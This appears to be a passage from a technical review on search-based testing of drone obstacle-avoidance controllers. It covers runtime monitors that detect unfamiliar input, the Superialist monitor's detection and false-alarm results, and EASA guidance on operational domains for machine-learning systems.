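In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025) generated about 5,000 simulated flights with Surrealist to find out what the failures had in common. Three researchers then labelled 731 flights from two sets, noting whether each was unsafe and whether the drone had hesitated. In a typical failure, the drone approached two boxes, turned back and forth, and then flew into the gap between them.

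The drone hesitated in 16 of the 25 unsafe flights in the first set (64%) and 123 of the 138 in the second (89%). With only one forward-facing camera, it had to turn to look for a route. In the other unsafe flights, it settled on a route without much hesitation but flew too close to a box.

The search may have influenced this pattern, since its score favours boxes that stand close together. For the first set, the team also changed the score to favour layouts where repeated flights took different paths. That change does not explain the pattern, because hesitation was more common in the second set, which came from the original search.

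### Tests of learned policies

Surrealist needs only the obstacle layout and the resulting flight path, so it could test a learned policy in the same way. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) adapted it to a four-legged robot.

Recent tests of learned drone policies have instead used random or hand-built courses. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes 1,000 runs on a randomly generated course, in which the policy had trouble backtracking. The policy from Lee and colleagues has the same weakness. In *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026), a learned policy succeeded in 14 of 17 real flights across three arenas. Both crashes in the densest arena happened in cluttered pockets.

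Random tests can reveal common weaknesses like these, but a search would be better at finding rare ones. Small, deliberate changes can also expose weaknesses. When Green and colleagues added one gate to a familiar racing course, the drone crashed.

A fair comparison would search for layouts that defeat each controller separately, using the same number of simulations, and then fly each controller on the layouts found for the other. Testing a learned policy only on layouts that defeat PX4-Avoidance would favour the learned policy, because the search would have targeted PX4-Avoidance's weaknesses.

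### Detecting unfamiliar input in flight

A neural network outputs a command for any image, however unlike its training data. A separate monitor can estimate how unfamiliar the input is, usually in one of three ways:

- Disagreement: several separately trained networks process the same input. If their commands differ widely, the input is probably unfamiliar.
- Reconstruction error: a network called an autoencoder compresses the input $x$ and tries to rebuild it as $\hat{x}$. Since it has learned to rebuild only familiar inputs, a large error $|x - \hat{x}|^2$ suggests an unfamiliar one.
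- Feature distance: the monitor takes the features $z$ that the network computes from the input and measures how far they lie from the training average $\mu$. A common measure is $(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$, where $\Sigma$ describes how much the features normally vary.

If the monitor's result crosses a threshold, the drone can switch to a hand-coded fallback, such as braking and hovering, or alert a human pilot. A lower threshold catches more problems but causes more false alarms. A monitor might detect that the sensor data itself is unusual, whereas the safety filter from Zhang, Lei and colleagues responds only to obstacles the sensor has picked up.

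The switch must happen early enough for the drone to stop. At 7 m/s, with a half-second detection delay and braking at 10 m/s², stopping takes about 6 metres.

Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues measured how well one such monitor works. Their system, Superialist, uses an autoencoder to watch PX4-Avoidance, which is hand-coded. It receives the headings that PX4-Avoidance commands, not camera images, so it detects unusual behaviour rather than unfamiliar input. The autoencoder trained on 17,191 five-second windows of normal flight. The team then tested it on the two labelled sets:

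| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant flights detected | 27 of 32 | 155 of 166 |
| Unsafe flights detected | 13 of 25 | 120 of 138 |
| Safe flights with a false alarm | 17 of 164 | 42 of 404 |

Superialist detected hesitation well but predicted danger less well, mainly because some hesitant flights ended safely and some unsafe flights involved no hesitation. The first alarm came an average of 50 seconds (first set) and 42 seconds (second set) before the drone was within a metre of an obstacle. The drone had time to react because it often hovered and turned for a long time before entering the gap.

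This method would be too slow for fast flight through a forest. It averages the error over four overlapping windows that together span 12.5 seconds, and it completes a new window only every 2.5 seconds. A drone flying at 7 m/s covers 17.5 metres in those 2.5 seconds.

False alarms would also matter more in everyday use, where unsafe flights should be much rarer than in these tests. If one flight in 100 were unsafe and the monitor had the same detection and false-alarm rates as in the second set, only about 8% of its alarms would come from unsafe flights. The real share might be higher, since the search had made even the safe test flights difficult. Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues note that one company has permission for a single pilot to supervise up to 20 drones at a US test site. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, about two of those 20 flights would raise a false alarm.

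The team suggests sending the alarms to the autopilot or a pilot, but did not test whether a fallback would have prevented the crashes. The racing drone MonoRace has a working fallback for bad accelerometer readings, but its engineers wrote it for one known fault, whereas a general monitor must also catch unforeseen problems.

### The operating domain in European guidance

Regulators expect developers to state the conditions in which a learned system will operate and to provide evidence that it is safe there. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning calls these conditions the operational domain for the whole system and the operational design domain for its learned component. For a drone, the operational domain might be daytime flight at up to 5 m/s in forests below a certain density. The operational design domain would include the range of images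 and speeds that the network must handle.

In a 2026 paper, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared domain, including robustness tests, performance monitoring and checks that the data are representative. Repeated flights through one sparse wood would therefore be poor evidence for a domain that includes dense forest. Search-based tests could add evidence about dangerous layouts within the domain, and run-time monitors could help detect when a drone has left it.

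EASA published its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA says the proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act and would create detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal prepares for AI that assists people and AI that works alongside them. A drone that flies itself without supervision would probably go beyond both categories. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

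Developers still have to work out much of the detail themselves. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into requirements for its learned component. Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues note that European regulations for consumer drones set technical requirements and operating limits, but typically do not require as deep a safety assessment as the rules for traditional aircraft.
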